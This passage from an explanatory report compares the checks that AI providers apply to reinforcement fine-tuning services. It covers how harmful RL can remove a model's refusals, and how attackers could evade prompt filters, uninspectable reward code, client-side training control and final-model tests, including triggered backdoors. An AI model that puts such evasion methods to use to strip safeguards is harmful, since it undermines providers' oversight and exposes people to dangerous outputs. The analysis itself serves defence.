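OpenAI also appears to have screened material before or during training, though the details are less clear. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says moderation was on by default. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, a customer complains that the company rejected an apparently harmless file as unsafe. The complaint involved GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, neither of which supports reinforcement fine-tuning.

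Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine tuning* describes a similar service for o4-mini in 2025. For fine-tuning in general, Microsoft screened the training data and rejected jobs with harmful content above a set severity level. It then tested the finished model for harmful responses before allowing its deployment.

Amazon still sells the kind of service that Huang and colleagues are concerned about. In February 2026, it added Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the Tinker attack, to its reinforcement fine-tuning service (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*). Amazon's published rules for training data on Nova 2 cover format, size and type of content, but not screening for harmful prompts.

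Amazon has changed how it describes its other checks. As of April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* warned that customers might have to pay for fine-tuning jobs that failed because automated tests found responses that broke a model developer's terms. It also said that Amazon might run classifiers on the inputs and outputs of fine-tuned models. A later version, published in October for AWS's European cloud, contains neither passage. It says only that Amazon may use automated abuse detection, and it exempts GPT-OSS-20B from a rule under which Amazon keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days. Customers and outsiders can no longer tell from this shorter text whether Amazon tests fine-tuned models, though the omissions don't prove that it has stopped.

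Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) for Tinker prohibit harmful uses and give the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers through automated or manual review. The company can immediately suspend a customer who breaks the rules. The terms describe neither screening of prompts before training nor testing of finished models, but the company may do either, since contracts rarely describe security procedures in detail.

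Thinking Machines Lab has a stricter policy for its own models. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), updated in July, bans customers from removing a model's safety measures to produce prohibited content. Harmful RL with that aim would clearly break this rule, but the rule would have to be enforced to stop an attacker.

### Comparing the possible checks

Screening prompts takes little compute and can stop an attack before training starts. But a reinforcement-learning training file contains no harmful answers, so a filter has less evidence of harm than it would in a harmful SFT file. Developers also use harmful prompts to train models to refuse, so a strict filter would block some safety training.

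A lenient filter might miss an attack, because training on a single request for a fake news article was enough to remove most refusals in experiments by Russinovich and colleagues. A dataset can contain one such prompt among thousands of ordinary ones, although the harmful prompt may have less effect when mixed with others.

The reward shows more clearly what the customer is trying to achieve. OpenAI runs the customer's grader on its own systems, so it can read the grading instructions. AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* describes a similar option, in which a model hosted by Amazon judges responses by the customer's written criteria. A provider could have another model check whether such instructions reward compliance with harmful requests.

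Reading the instructions is harder when the customer supplies code. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models*, the customer's function can call outside services. The actual scoring rule may therefore be on a computer that Amazon can't inspect. Bait was designed for cases like this. It would also be technically feasible on Amazon's service, because Amazon samples the responses, sends them for scoring and runs GRPO itself, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

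Such defenses may be less suitable for Tinker. Huang and colleagues assume that customers can't alter the sampling or the updates, but *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Tinker as letting users control their own training algorithms. If a customer's program converts the rewards into advantages before sending them back, the provider has no raw rewards to compare or reverse. To use these defenses, it would have to restrict what customers can do, which would make the service less useful to researchers.

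The company can test the finished model without knowing how the customer trained it. This should work well against ordinary harmful RL, because the loss of refusals usually spreads far beyond the training prompts. A fairly small, varied set of harmful requests would reveal a model that now complies with most of them, even if the attacker trained it on a topic the test doesn't cover.

Such a test can still miss a model that behaves safely until a prompt contains a secret trigger. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that both the training data and the finished model can look harmless in this kind of attack. A provider that hosts the model can also moderate its responses, so the provider has another chance to catch harmful behavior once someone uses the trigger.

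The test also has to come before the customer gets the model. Amazon gives customers access to intermediate versions during training, so testing only the final version would be too late for those. Tinker's terms allow the company to let customers download the weights of certain open models, including versions they have trained. Once a customer has downloaded a model, the provider can't moderate its responses or withdraw it, and suspending the customer's account won't stop them from using it.
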